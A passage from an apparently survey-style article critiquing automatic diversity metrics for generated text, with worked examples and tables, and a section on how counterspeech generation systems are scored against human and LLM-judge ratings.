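| Score | Sensible: GPT-4 Turbo | Sensible: Qwen2.5 | Sensible: Llama 3.1 | Nonsense: GPT-4 Turbo | Nonsense: Qwen2.5 | Nonsense: Llama 3.1 |
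|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, runs of 3 | 73.5 | 68.4 | 66.6 | 27.6 | 35.3 | 39.8 |
| Distinct-4 | 61.7 | 58.6 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 79.4 | 66.6 |
| Entropy, word pairs | 59.2 | 57.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 | 88.5 | 74.4 |
| Vendi, embeddings, q = 0.5 | 80.2 | 72.3 | 76.9 | 81.1 | 88.2 | 69.8 |

The Vendi score is the most consistent. Self-BLEU does fairly well on sensible sentences, but on nonsense it agrees with GPT-4o less often than chance, since shuffled words rarely form matching sequences. Distinct-4 and entropy are close to chance even on good text, so Zhang, Peng and Bollegala are too generous in describing form-based scores as reliable there.

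The entropy results are hard to interpret. The published averages are between 9 and 10.3, but the entropy of four sentences with about 50 word pairs can't exceed 5.6 bits, so these figures must come from many sets pooled together. It is unclear how a pooled score can be used to choose between two single sets. Entropy also rose from 9.52 to 9.66 when paraphrases replaced half of the sentences, even though the set had become less varied in meaning.

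The advantage of embeddings also depends on the task. When the models had to explain why a statement makes no sense, self-BLEU and the Vendi score both agreed with GPT-4o about 77% of the time. When they had to describe how two concepts are related, self-BLEU agreed about 60% of the time and the Vendi score about 67%.

Using GPT-4o instead of people made a large test affordable, but it weakens the results in several ways:

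- GPT-4o is only an approximation of human opinion. On 70 pairs of sensible sets, it agreed with five trained annotators 80.6% of the time on average. If a score agrees with GPT-4o 80.2% of the time and their errors are independent, it agrees with people only about 68% of the time.
- The annotators saw no nonsense. The prompt told GPT-4o not to treat nonsense as real diversity, which is a sensible rule, but the right half of the table has no human check.
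- The test left out pairs whose average ratings differed by less than 0.5, so the hardest cases are missing.

GPT-4o was also unreliable when asked directly which of two sets was more diverse. It chose the second set 87% of the time, even though Zhang, Peng and Bollegala had randomly swapped the order, so they had it rate each set instead. The human judgments are an imperfect standard too, because the five annotators agreed only moderately with one another (0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

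### Three scores and how much evidence they add

Papers often report distinct-n, entropy and self-BLEU together, and a reader may take three improvements as three pieces of evidence. They usually amount to little more than one, because all three scores come from the same n-grams. If k scores are equally reliable and their errors have an average correlation of r, they are worth as much as

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

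independent scores. With three scores and an invented correlation of 0.9, that is 3/2.8, or 1.07. Adding an embedding-based score helps more, since it can detect paraphrases that the others miss.

Disagreement is often more useful, because each score ignores something different. After ruling out differences in text length and settings, a researcher can look for these causes:

| Pattern | Possible cause |
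|---|---|
| Distinct-1 falls, entropy rises | The system uses fewer words, but more evenly |
| Distinct-n falls, self-BLEU stays the same | Texts repeat themselves but not one another |
| Self-BLEU rises, distinct-n hardly changes | Many texts share a long phrase |
| All three improve, an embedding-based score doesn't | The system rewords the same answers |
| All three improve, quality ratings fall | The text has become more random |

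None of these patterns is proof, so someone should read a sample of the texts. The scores may also disagree because one measures the output for each prompt separately and another pools all the output. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses terms from ecology for this distinction. Alpha diversity is the variety within each group, beta diversity is the difference between groups, and gamma diversity is the total.

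### When richness falls and evenness rises

Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, shows that even two kinds of entropy can move in opposite directions on the same texts. The study uses Rényi entropy, a family of scores that includes the ordinary (Shannon) entropy:

H_α = (1/(1 − α)) × log₂ Σ p^α

Here p is each word's share of the text, and α is the order. The higher the order, the more the score depends on the most common words. Scores of order 1 and infinity are calculated as limits of the formula. The last two columns below show scores of four orders for the earlier pair of 100-word sets. In one set, a single word fills half the text and 50 others occur once each, while in the other, 50 words occur twice each.

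| Order | What it depends on | One word 50 times | All words twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The number of different words (richness) | 5.67 bits | 5.64 bits |
| 1 | All the words, by their share | 3.82 bits | 5.64 bits |
| 2 | The chance that two random words match | 1.97 bits | 5.64 bits |
| Infinity | The share of the most common word | 1.00 bit | 5.64 bits |

Srivastava had GPT-2 write text, trained it further on that text and repeated the process for nine generations. Each run used a different temperature to generate the training text, but all runs used the same settings to generate the text for measurement. The next table shows how the scores changed from the original model to the ninth generation in texts of equal length. The last row gives the final perplexity divided by the original perplexity on a Jane Austen novel that the model had not trained on. A higher ratio means the model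 has become worse at predicting human writing.

| Measure | T = 0.9 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different words | −87% | −43% | +85% | +248% |
| Entropy, order 0 (bits) | −2.91 | −0.81 | +0.88 | +1.80 |
| Entropy, order 1 (bits) | −2.26 | +0.08 | +3.14 | +4.87 |
| Entropy, order 2 (bits) | −0.89 | +0.94 | +4.87 | +7.25 |
| Distinct-2 | −0.485 | +0.024 | +0.335 | +0.337 |
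| Self-BLEU, runs of up to 4 | +0.197 | −0.019 | −0.060 | −0.067 |
| Perplexity ratio | 7.8 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 109.8 |

At most temperatures, all the diversity scores agree on whether diversity rose or fell, but at 1.0 they disagree. There, the model lost 43% of its vocabulary, a fall of 0.81 bits, while order-2 entropy rose by 0.94 bits, which means that two randomly chosen words became about half as likely to match. Ordinary entropy, distinct-2 and self-BLEU barely moved. A paper that reported only those three would have suggested that little had changed, although the model had become considerably worse at predicting human text.

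For texts of equal length, distinct-1 is the number of different words divided by a constant, so it must have fallen by the same 43%, even though the absolute drop of 0.065 also looks small.

The rise in evenness came almost entirely from common function words. The share of "the" dropped from 4.9% to 1.8%, and entropy of every order fell once the 50 most common words were excluded. Text with so few function words may well be ungrammatical, though Srivastava did not test this.

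Sample length can also reverse the result. In samples of up to 1,000 words, the ninth generation used more distinct words than the original model. Only samples of 8,000 words or more showed a loss of vocabulary in every run.

Lower richness with higher evenness isn't always a bad sign. The combination also appeared when Srivastava trained GPT-2 on human text, which lowered the model's perplexity to 0.60 times its original value. Srivastava recommends reporting entropy at several orders, for a stated amount of text, alongside a separate measure of quality. The study includes no human ratings, so it doesn't show which order, if any, comes closest to what readers mean by diversity.

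### Comparing quality at equal diversity

In Srivastava's results, the model with the worst perplexity produced the most diverse text. But poor quality lowers human ratings of diversity. In a pilot study, Tevet and Berant found that people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor responses. In the main study, they had workers rate the quality of one response first and then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity.

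*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* may show the same effect in newer models. Three people rated the diversity of sets of five stories from each of three systems on 30 prompts. Their ratings put the systems in the same order as the paper's automatic score, but they rated one system relatively lower than the score did, possibly because its stories were poor. With only three systems, a random score would match the human order one time in six.

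One solution is to compare systems over a range of temperatures. Suppose system A has a distinct-2 of 0.60 and a quality rating of 4.0, while system B has 0.70 and 3.6, so neither is clearly better. If lowering B's temperature brings its distinct-2 down to 0.60 and raises its quality to 4.2, then B is better at that level of diversity. Plotting quality against diversity at many temperatures gives a curve for each system. The curves may cross, in which case the better system depends on how much variety the user needs.

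Khoriaty and colleagues instead include quality in the score. A language model reads several responses to a prompt in turn, and the program measures how surprising the last one is to the model, in bits per byte of text. If the responses are repetitive, the earlier ones make the last one easy to predict. Random text would also score high on this measure, so the program multiplies it by a coherence term, which is lower when the individual responses are improbable.

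When the score was computed with Qwen2.5-3B, pure noise got only 0.05, while a set of coherent responses of three kinds got 0.19. But responses of several kinds with scrambled wording got 0.29, more than the coherent set, so the coherence term doesn't always rank sets correctly. On real output, the score fell from 0.48 for a model before instruction training to 0.28 after all the later training stages. Length-adjusted distinct-n and Sentence-BERT also showed a drop in diversity.

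Computer programs are easier to check than ordinary text, because running one shows whether it works and what it does. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) runs generated code to measure quality and diversity together, but has to rely on LLM judges for ordinary text.

### Precision, recall, fidelity and coverage

If a set of human texts shows what good and varied output looks like, two scores can separate poor quality from missing variety. Le Bronnec and colleagues adapt precision and recall from image generation. These are not the precision and recall of BLEU or BERTScore, because they compare whole sets of texts. The program turns each text into a vector and draws a ball around it that reaches to its kth nearest neighbor in the same set. Then

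- precision is the share of generated texts that fall inside some reference text's ball;
- recall is the share of reference texts that fall inside some generated text's ball.

In a simple example, each text is a point on a line and k is 1. The references are two sports articles at 1 and 2 and two political ones at 8 and 9. A system writes only about sport, with texts at 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4. The reference balls cover 0 to 3 and 7 to 10, which includes all four generated texts, so precision is 1. The generated balls cover 0.8 to 2.8, which includes only the two sports references, so recall is 0.5.

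Le Bronnec and colleagues used 4,000 texts from each source and set k to 4. Instruction-tuned models had higher precision and lower recall than the same models without instruction tuning, and larger models had higher recall. On biographies, recall correlated with distinct-4 and self-BLEU, but precision did not. Recall also agreed with ratings of variety, but those ratings came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, in what the researchers call a "mock-human evaluation".

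Precision and recall count a text as inside or outside, whatever its distance from the boundary. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, use distances instead, with the two ways of matching that distinguish BERTScore from MoverScore. Let N be the average distance from each generated text to its nearest reference, W the cost of the cheapest flow that gives every reference its full share, and κ the average distance between two random references. Then

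fidelity = exp(−N/κ)

diversity = exp(−(W − N)/κ)

In the example, N is 0.25. The optimal flow has to send two of the sports texts to the political references, so W is 3.3, and κ is 3.75. Fidelity is 0.94 because the texts the system wrote are close to the references, and diversity is only 0.44 because a topic is missing.

Wang, Manole and colleagues tested the scores on collections of scientific papers and Wikipedia articles with known topics. As they added topics that were also in the reference set, the diversity score rose in all ten collections, while the fidelity score had no significant trend in eight.

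They also tested whether diversity predicts how useful a dataset is for training. They had a language model write variations on school mathematics problems, starting from 0.1% to 10% of an existing collection, and trained a small model on each of the seven resulting datasets. The datasets' diversity scores had a correlation of 0.973 with the trained models' accuracy on new problems. Accuracy is a practical standard that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. But the datasets started from different numbers of original problems, so any measure that rises with that number would also correlate strongly with accuracy.

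These methods all need a suitable reference set, and they penalize variety outside it. An original story unlike any of the references would lower precision or fidelity.

### Diversity and creativity

Some researchers use diversity scores to measure creativity, but recent evidence gives little support for this practice. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 short stories by people and 100 by five language models. Human readers rated each story for creativity and ten related qualities, such as originality and surprise, without knowing who or what had written it.

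Most correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were between −0.2 and 0.2. Length-adjusted distinct-n had weak negative correlations with originality and surprise, none of them significant. The difference in meaning between a story's sentences, measured with Sentence-BERT, also tended to correlate negatively with the ratings. Tutone and colleagues suggest that readers want the ideas in a story to be connected as well as varied.

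Tutone and colleagues calculated the scores within single stories, and the readers rated each story by itself, so these results don't show that the scores fail to measure diversity. If a system wrote 100 highly rated stories with the same plot, neither the ratings nor the scores would show the repetition.

An LLM judge rated creativity too differently from the readers to replace them. The readers gave the human stories 3.16 out of 5 and the machine-written stories 3.27. The judge gave every machine-written story a 5, and its ratings of the human stories had a Kendall correlation of only 0.23 with the readers'.

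## Relevance, language quality and diversity scores together in counterspeech research

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges a hateful post or tries to calm the conversation, as an alternative to deleting the post or banning its author. Charities and volunteers write these replies by hand, but they can't keep up with the number of hateful posts, so researchers have built systems that generate replies automatically.

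Counterspeech needs to be relevant, well written and varied. A reply that defends people with disabilities is no use under a post attacking Muslims, however well written it is. Clumsy English makes any reply easier to dismiss. A system that answers every post by asking the author to follow the site's rules may write good English, but its replies soon look automatic. Counterspeech researchers have therefore reported scores for all three qualities together, in one case alongside human judgments of the same systems.

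### A system scored on all three qualities

In 2021, the GRUEN team published a counterspeech system called GPS. It works in three steps:

1. It collects the human-written replies in its training data and adds 30,000 to 40,000 new ones from a small neural network, which writes them from random noise without seeing any hateful post.
2. A BERT classifier discards the ungrammatical candidates. On one dataset, this cut 30,000 generated replies to 15,400.
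3. For each hateful post, the system picks the candidate whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to that of the post.

The third step needs an adjustment because a good reply's embedding isn't necessarily similar to that of the post it answers. The system first converts each reply's embedding e into e′ = (W + B × I)e, where I is the identity matrix. It learns W and B during training so that each reply's converted embedding is close to its post's embedding.

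The team tested GPS on three datasets. CONAN has 408 hateful statements in English, with an average of 9.5 replies each by trained experts. The other two come from the social networks Reddit (5,257 posts) and Gab (14,614 posts), with just under three replies per post. GPS had four competitors:

- Seq2Seq, a standard neural network that turns a post into a reply;
- MMI, the method Li and colleagues were testing when they introduced distinct-n;
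- SpaceFusion, which aims for relevance and diversity together;
- BART, a larger model that had already learned from a great deal of ordinary text.

Two undergraduate assistants then compared the systems on 100 posts per dataset, without knowing which system had produced which reply. The team left out SpaceFusion because of its poor automatic scores. For each post, the assistants chose the most relevant of the four replies and the one with the best language quality. For diversity, they compared groups of ten replies from each system and chose the most varied group. They could declare ties, and a system's human score is the share of comparisons it won or tied.

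This "winner selection" is easy for raters but gives little information about the losers. A system that always comes a close second scores 0, the same as one that always comes last.

### Relevance and language quality

The results for CONAN look good for the metrics:

| System | MoverScore | BERTScore | Human choices, relevance | GRUEN | Human choices, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 10.9 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
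| BART | 7.1 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Seq2Seq | 4.4 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| MMI | 3.9 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

BERTScore and the human raters rank the four systems in the same order for relevance, but BERTScores range only from 0.82 to 0.85, while the human scores range from 0.08 to 0.83. BART leads Seq2Seq by 0.01 on BERTScore and by 0.51 in the human scores. Some of that contrast comes from winner selection, which can turn a small but consistent advantage into a large share of wins. Even so, a reader could not tell from the BERTScores alone that one of these gaps matters much more than the others.

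The next table counts how often each score puts two systems in the same order as the raters across all three datasets. These counts were calculated from the paper's published figures and do not appear in the paper itself. Four systems make six pairs per dataset, or 18 in all, but the raters gave one pair equal relevance scores. The last column leaves out GPS. BM25 is a search-engine formula that measures word overlap between the reply and the hateful post, giving more weight to rare words.

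| Score | Quality | Same order | Tied | Opposite order | Same order, without GPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Relevance | 16 | 1 | 0 | 7 of 8 |
| MoverScore | Relevance | 15 | 2 | 0 | 8 of 8 |
| BLEU, up to word pairs | Relevance | 16 | 0 | 1 | 7 of 8 |
| ROUGE-2 | Relevance | 16 | 1 | 0 | 8 of 8 |
| BM25 | Relevance | 15 | 0 | 2 | 6 of 8 |
| GRUEN | Language quality | 16 | 1 | 1 | 9 of 9 |
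| Distinct-2 | Diversity | 12 | 6 | 0 | 3 of 9 |
| Entropy-2 | Diversity | 11 | 0 | 7 | 3 of 9 |
| Self-BLEU-2 | Diversity | 14 | 1 | 3 | 5 of 9 |

The same four systems appear in every dataset, so the counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Still, the relevance scores clearly agree well with human ratings here, and BERTScore and MoverScore do no better than BLEU and ROUGE-2. The 2021 systems differed so much in quality that counting shared words was enough to rank them.

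The team split the data by pairs of post and reply, not by post, which may also have helped the metrics agree with the raters. CONAN has nine or ten replies per post, so nearly every test post also appears in the training data with other replies, and GPS can reuse those replies word for word. One GPS reply printed in the paper differs by a single "the" from a reply that the paper quotes elsewhere as a good answer to a different post. Reusing human replies would raise GPS's relevance scores from both the raters and the metrics.

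### A metric that shares a part with the system

GRUEN's result calls for more caution because GPS and GRUEN contain nearly the same component. Both use a BERT classifier trained on the CoLA sentences. GPS uses its classifier to discard ungrammatical candidates, and GRUEN uses its own to score grammaticality, which is the most effective part of the metric. GPS has therefore already removed many of the replies that GRUEN would score low, including any good ones that both classifiers wrongly reject.

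In the team's ablation, skipping the grammar check lowered both GPS's GRUEN score and its relevance score. Better grammar probably explains some of the difference, but without human ratings of the unfiltered replies, it's impossible to tell how much comes from the shared classifier.

The comparison with BART hints that GRUEN is biased toward GPS. On Reddit, GRUEN scores GPS higher than BART (0.75 to 0.72), while the raters slightly preferred BART's language (0.51 to 0.48). On Gab, GPS leads by 0.04 on GRUEN and by 0.01 in the human ratings. With about 200 judgments per dataset, differences this small in the human ratings could easily be due to chance.

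The three systems without a grammar filter provide better evidence for GRUEN. On every dataset, GRUEN ranks BART first, Seq2Seq second and MMI third, as the human raters did. A team that filters its output with one grammar classifier should measure the result with an unrelated classifier or human raters.

### Three diversity scores that disagree

The diversity scores agree with the raters on one dataset and mostly fail on another. Lower self-BLEU means more diversity.

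| Dataset and system | Distinct-2 | Entropy-2 | Self-BLEU-2 | Human choices, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONAN, GPS | 0.27 | 7.41 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| CONAN, MMI | 0.23 | 6.41 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| CONAN, Seq2Seq | 0.23 | 6.63 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| CONAN, BART | 0.23 | 7.80 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Reddit, GPS | 0.53 | 7.61 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Reddit, MMI | 0.32 | 6.76 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Reddit, Seq2Seq | 0.24 | 6.61 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
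| Reddit, BART | 0.19 | 6.63 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

On Reddit, distinct-2 and self-BLEU-2 both rank the systems in the same order as the human raters. On CONAN, entropy-2 ranks BART as the most diverse system, but the raters chose it least often. Self-BLEU-2 ranks GPS first, as the raters did, but reverses their order for the other three systems. Distinct-2 does not distinguish among those three.

Longer replies are one possible reason for BART's high entropy. Longer output tends to have high entropy and low distinct-1, and BART also has the lowest distinct-1 on CONAN (0.04, against 0.06 for the others). The results tables don't give reply lengths, so this is a guess. The raters saw ten replies at a time, while the scores cover all of a system's test output, so the raters may have noticed phrases shared between replies that barely affect the scores.

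The human ranking on CONAN is uncertain. Two raters assessed 100 posts in groups of ten, which gives only 20 diversity judgments per dataset. The shares for MMI, Seq2Seq and BART correspond to 11, 10 and 8 judgments, so one fewer for MMI would tie it with Seq2Seq. These differences are too small to show that self-BLEU is wrong. The human scores on Reddit are further apart, especially between GPS and the rest, so the agreement there is better evidence.

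Distinct-2, self-BLEU-2 and the raters all rank GPS as the most diverse system on every dataset. Among the other three systems, self-BLEU-2 matches the raters' ordering on five of nine pairs, and distinct-2 and entropy-2 match it on three each.

The team also argues that relevance and diversity go together, because replies that address the specifics of each post will differ from one another. Over five systems and three datasets, BM25 correlates with entropy-1 at 0.47 and with self-BLEU-1 at −0.60. These correlations come mostly from GPS, which does well on both qualities, and SpaceFusion, which does badly on both. Without those two systems, the correlations shrink to about 0.22 and −0.25. For the other three systems, the raters' choices contradict the argument, because on all three datasets they picked BART most often of the three for relevance and least often for diversity.

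### A ranking opposite to the human one

Automatic scores did far worse in a much larger experiment from July 2026. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) used the language model LLaMA2-13B to answer 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. They tried 36 configurations, some with further training and some with extra information in the prompt, such as the thread or the user's earlier comments.

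They calculated seven indicators for each configuration: relevance, diversity, readability, toxicity, difference from the original model's replies, and two kinds of similarity to the user's own writing. They merged the seven rankings into one, chose six configurations from its top and bottom, and added the original model. Crowdworkers rated 20 typical replies from each of these seven configurations. One group of 2,444 saw only the toxic comment and the reply, and another group of 2,353 also saw information about the conversation and the user.

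Several indicators depend on a measure of text similarity, so Cima and colleagues calculated them separately with ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore. The table shows the Kendall correlations they report between rankings of the seven configurations, and the number of matching pairs each correlation implies.

| Rankings compared | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE version and raters without context | −0.05 | 10 of 21 |
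| ROUGE version and raters with context | −0.43 | 6 of 21 |
| BERTScore version and raters with context | −0.71 | 3 of 21 |
| The two groups of raters | 0.62 | 17 of 21 |

The −0.71 doesn't show how well BERTScore measures relevance, because the automatic ranking also includes readability and toxicity, which don't use BERTScore. The relevance indicator also differs from the BERTScore relevance figures for GPS, because it compares the reply with the toxic comment rather than with a reference. The human ranking combines several qualities too, including truthfulness and persuasiveness. The comparison covers only seven configurations, six of which Cima and colleagues chose for their extreme positions in the automatic ranking.

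Their analysis of the replies suggests why the rankings diverged. For each configuration, the table gives the ROUGE-based diversity, the average reply length in tokens, and the share of replies that show no sign of a moderator's message, such as an appeal to be respectful.

| Configuration | Diversity | Length | No moderating language | Raters, compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
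| Original model | 0.56 | 56 | 0% | – |
| With thread | 0.57 | 59 | 0% | similar or better |
| With thread and user's comments | 0.62 | 74 | 0% | similar or better |
| Trained on Reddit replies to hate speech, with user's comments | 0.77 | 12 | 36% | worse |
| Trained on counterspeech and Reddit conversations | 0.79 | 19 | 81% | worse |
| Trained on two counterspeech datasets, with user's comments | 0.82 | 14 | 66% | worse |
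| Trained on counterspeech and Reddit conversations, with thread and user's comments | 0.85 | 17 | 91% | worse |

Each of the four configurations that the raters disliked has higher diversity than any of the three they liked. The original model writes long, polite, rather formulaic messages, while the further-trained versions write short remarks that resemble ordinary forum comments. These remarks vary more but often don't work as counterspeech. The indicator for difference from the original model adds to the mismatch with human ratings, because it gives higher scores to configurations whose replies differ more from the ones people preferred.

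This shows that a higher diversity score can accompany worse replies. It doesn't show that the score fails to measure diversity, since nobody asked the raters to judge diversity. Cima and colleagues also cite a 2024 field experiment in which machine-written replies tailored to the post could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts. If that holds more widely, repeating a good message may sometimes be better than varying it. Cima and colleagues' own raters judged only how persuasive a reply seemed likely to be.

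Individual raters hardly agreed, with Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) averaging 0.004. Averages over so many raters can still be informative. Each reply received about 240 ratings per group, which would bring the reliability of its average to roughly 0.5 by the standard formula, and each configuration's average combines 20 replies. The 17 matching pairs between the two groups also suggest that the human ranking contains a real signal, but the exact order of configurations with similar scores means little.

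### Replies that take the wrong side

Relevance, language quality and diversity also don't capture whether a reply opposes the hateful post, which is essential to counterspeech. A fluent reply that agrees with the post shares its topic and much of its vocabulary, so it could score well on BM25 and GRUEN, and embedding similarity to a reference may not penalize it enough. In the experiment by Cima and colleagues, up to 13% of the replies from one of the seven configurations were toxic. The raters saw none of these because the researchers had selected typical replies.

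Newer papers also check separately whether replies oppose the post. *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025) still reports distinct-2 and entropy-2 but also uses a classifier to decide whether each reply is counterspeech, partly because a good reply may use a different strategy from the reference and so get a low similarity score. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026) uses an entailment model to compare the reply's position with that of the post. It also reports BERTScore, a repetition rate, LLM judges' ratings and human ratings.

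Even the simple scores in these papers need a definition, because two of the papers describe the repetition rate differently while citing the same 2014 paper for it. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* describes it as the share of replies that are exact duplicates, and *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (Damo, Cabrio and Villata, 2025) as the share of repeated n-grams within a reply.

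### Similarity to the reference and ratings of single replies

Damo and colleagues also tested four reference-based metrics against human ratings of individual replies. Their system finds passages in United Nations and European Union documents and gives summaries of them to a language model, which writes the reply. Twenty-six volunteers rated 90 replies to ten hateful posts on a scale of 1 to 3 for relevance, factuality, cogency (the quality of the argument) and correctness (grammar and freedom from toxic language).

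None of the correlations for BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L or BERTScore was significant after correcting for the number of tests. The Spearman correlation between BERTScore and relevance was 0.03, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.24. The sample is too small to rule out a weak relationship, but a strong one is unlikely on these texts.

The references may be part of the problem. Ten of the 90 replies came from the dataset that supplies the references, and the volunteers rated these least relevant, at 2.07 on average, compared with 2.58 to 2.75 for the language models. If the metrics compared those ten replies with themselves, they would have given perfect scores to the worst-rated texts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was also only 0.02 among the replies written with retrieved documents, and none of those replies was a reference. The narrow range of relevance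 ratings for the language models probably weakened the correlations too.

BERTScore also contradicts the human evaluation of whether looking up documents helps. The table compares each model with and without the lookup, using the search method that people evaluated. The BERTScores cover 5,003 posts, and the human results cover ten posts.

| Model | BERTScore, without | BERTScore, with | Relevance, without | Relevance, with | Votes for best reply, without | Votes for best reply, with |
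|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.858 | 0.851 | 2.72 | 2.66 | 33 | 67 |
| Command R 7B | 0.859 | 0.852 | 2.63 | 2.75 | 7 | 26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.858 | 0.854 | 2.58 | 2.60 | 11 | 24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.858 | 0.854 | 2.60 | 2.68 | 14 | 71 |

With documents, BERTScore falls slightly for all four models, while the votes for best reply at least double. Relevance rises slightly for three of the four. The votes reflect more than relevance, and the volunteers rated the replies with documents much higher for factuality. Added facts make a reply less similar to a reference that doesn't contain them, which would explain the drop in BERTScore.

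Distinct-2 rose for every model when the lookup was added, from 0.10–0.15 to 0.15–0.19. In a smaller test with GPT-4o mini, the documents also made replies longer. Longer text usually lowers distinct-2, so length is unlikely to explain the increase. The volunteers didn't rate diversity, so the distinct-2 scores can't be compared with human ratings.

Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2025) collected much more human data for *CSEval*, in which five annotators with research experience in hate speech rated 7,926 replies by five systems, including GPS. They rated relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability for use without editing, and their agreement rose from 0.47 to 0.68 after a second round. *CSEval* reports that none of the existing automatic methods tested reliably measured these qualities. In one example, similarity metrics give a higher score to a reply that makes valid general points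 than to one that rebuts the stereotype behind the post, although people preferred the rebuttal.

### Language models as judges of counterspeech

An LLM judge can read the hateful post itself, which should help because a post can have many good replies. Hengle and colleagues improved agreement with the experts by having a language model draft detailed scoring instructions and revise them where its scores differed most from the experts'. *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation* (2024) had an LLM judge compare replies in pairs, as in a tournament, and the resulting rankings of whole systems closely followed human preferences.

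Scoring single replies is harder. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) had 12 open models score 1,400 human-written replies from CSEval and compared their scores with the experts'. It measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large differences more than small ones. A kappa of 0 again means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

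| Quality | Highest weighted kappa | Highest Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Suitability | 0.03 | 0.05 |

These are the best results out of 36 combinations of model and prompt for each quality, so a typical combination did worse. Four of the models gave every reply the lowest possible score in nearly all their tests. Judges also agreed with one another more than with the experts, so agreement between several judges is poor evidence that they are right. When two of them compared the coherence of pairs of replies, their agreement with each other was 0.76, but neither's agreement with the experts exceeded 0.21.

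The test has two limits. Alali and colleagues left out commercial models so that others could reproduce the results, but Hengle and colleagues had found GPT-4 much closer to the experts than open models were. The expert scores also cover a narrow range. About 80% of the replies received a 1 or 2 out of 5 for relevance and none received a 5, which makes them hard to rank. Such low scores are strange because people wrote these replies and the dataset uses them as references. Either many of them are poor references or the experts used the scale very strictly. If the references are poor, high similarity to them would be weak evidence of relevance.

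Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2026) argue in *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation* that rankings matter more than scores for validating automatic evaluators. Their tournament results suggest that these evaluators can rank systems, but they are not ready to approve individual replies for automatic posting, since none of the 12 open models did better than chance on suitability.
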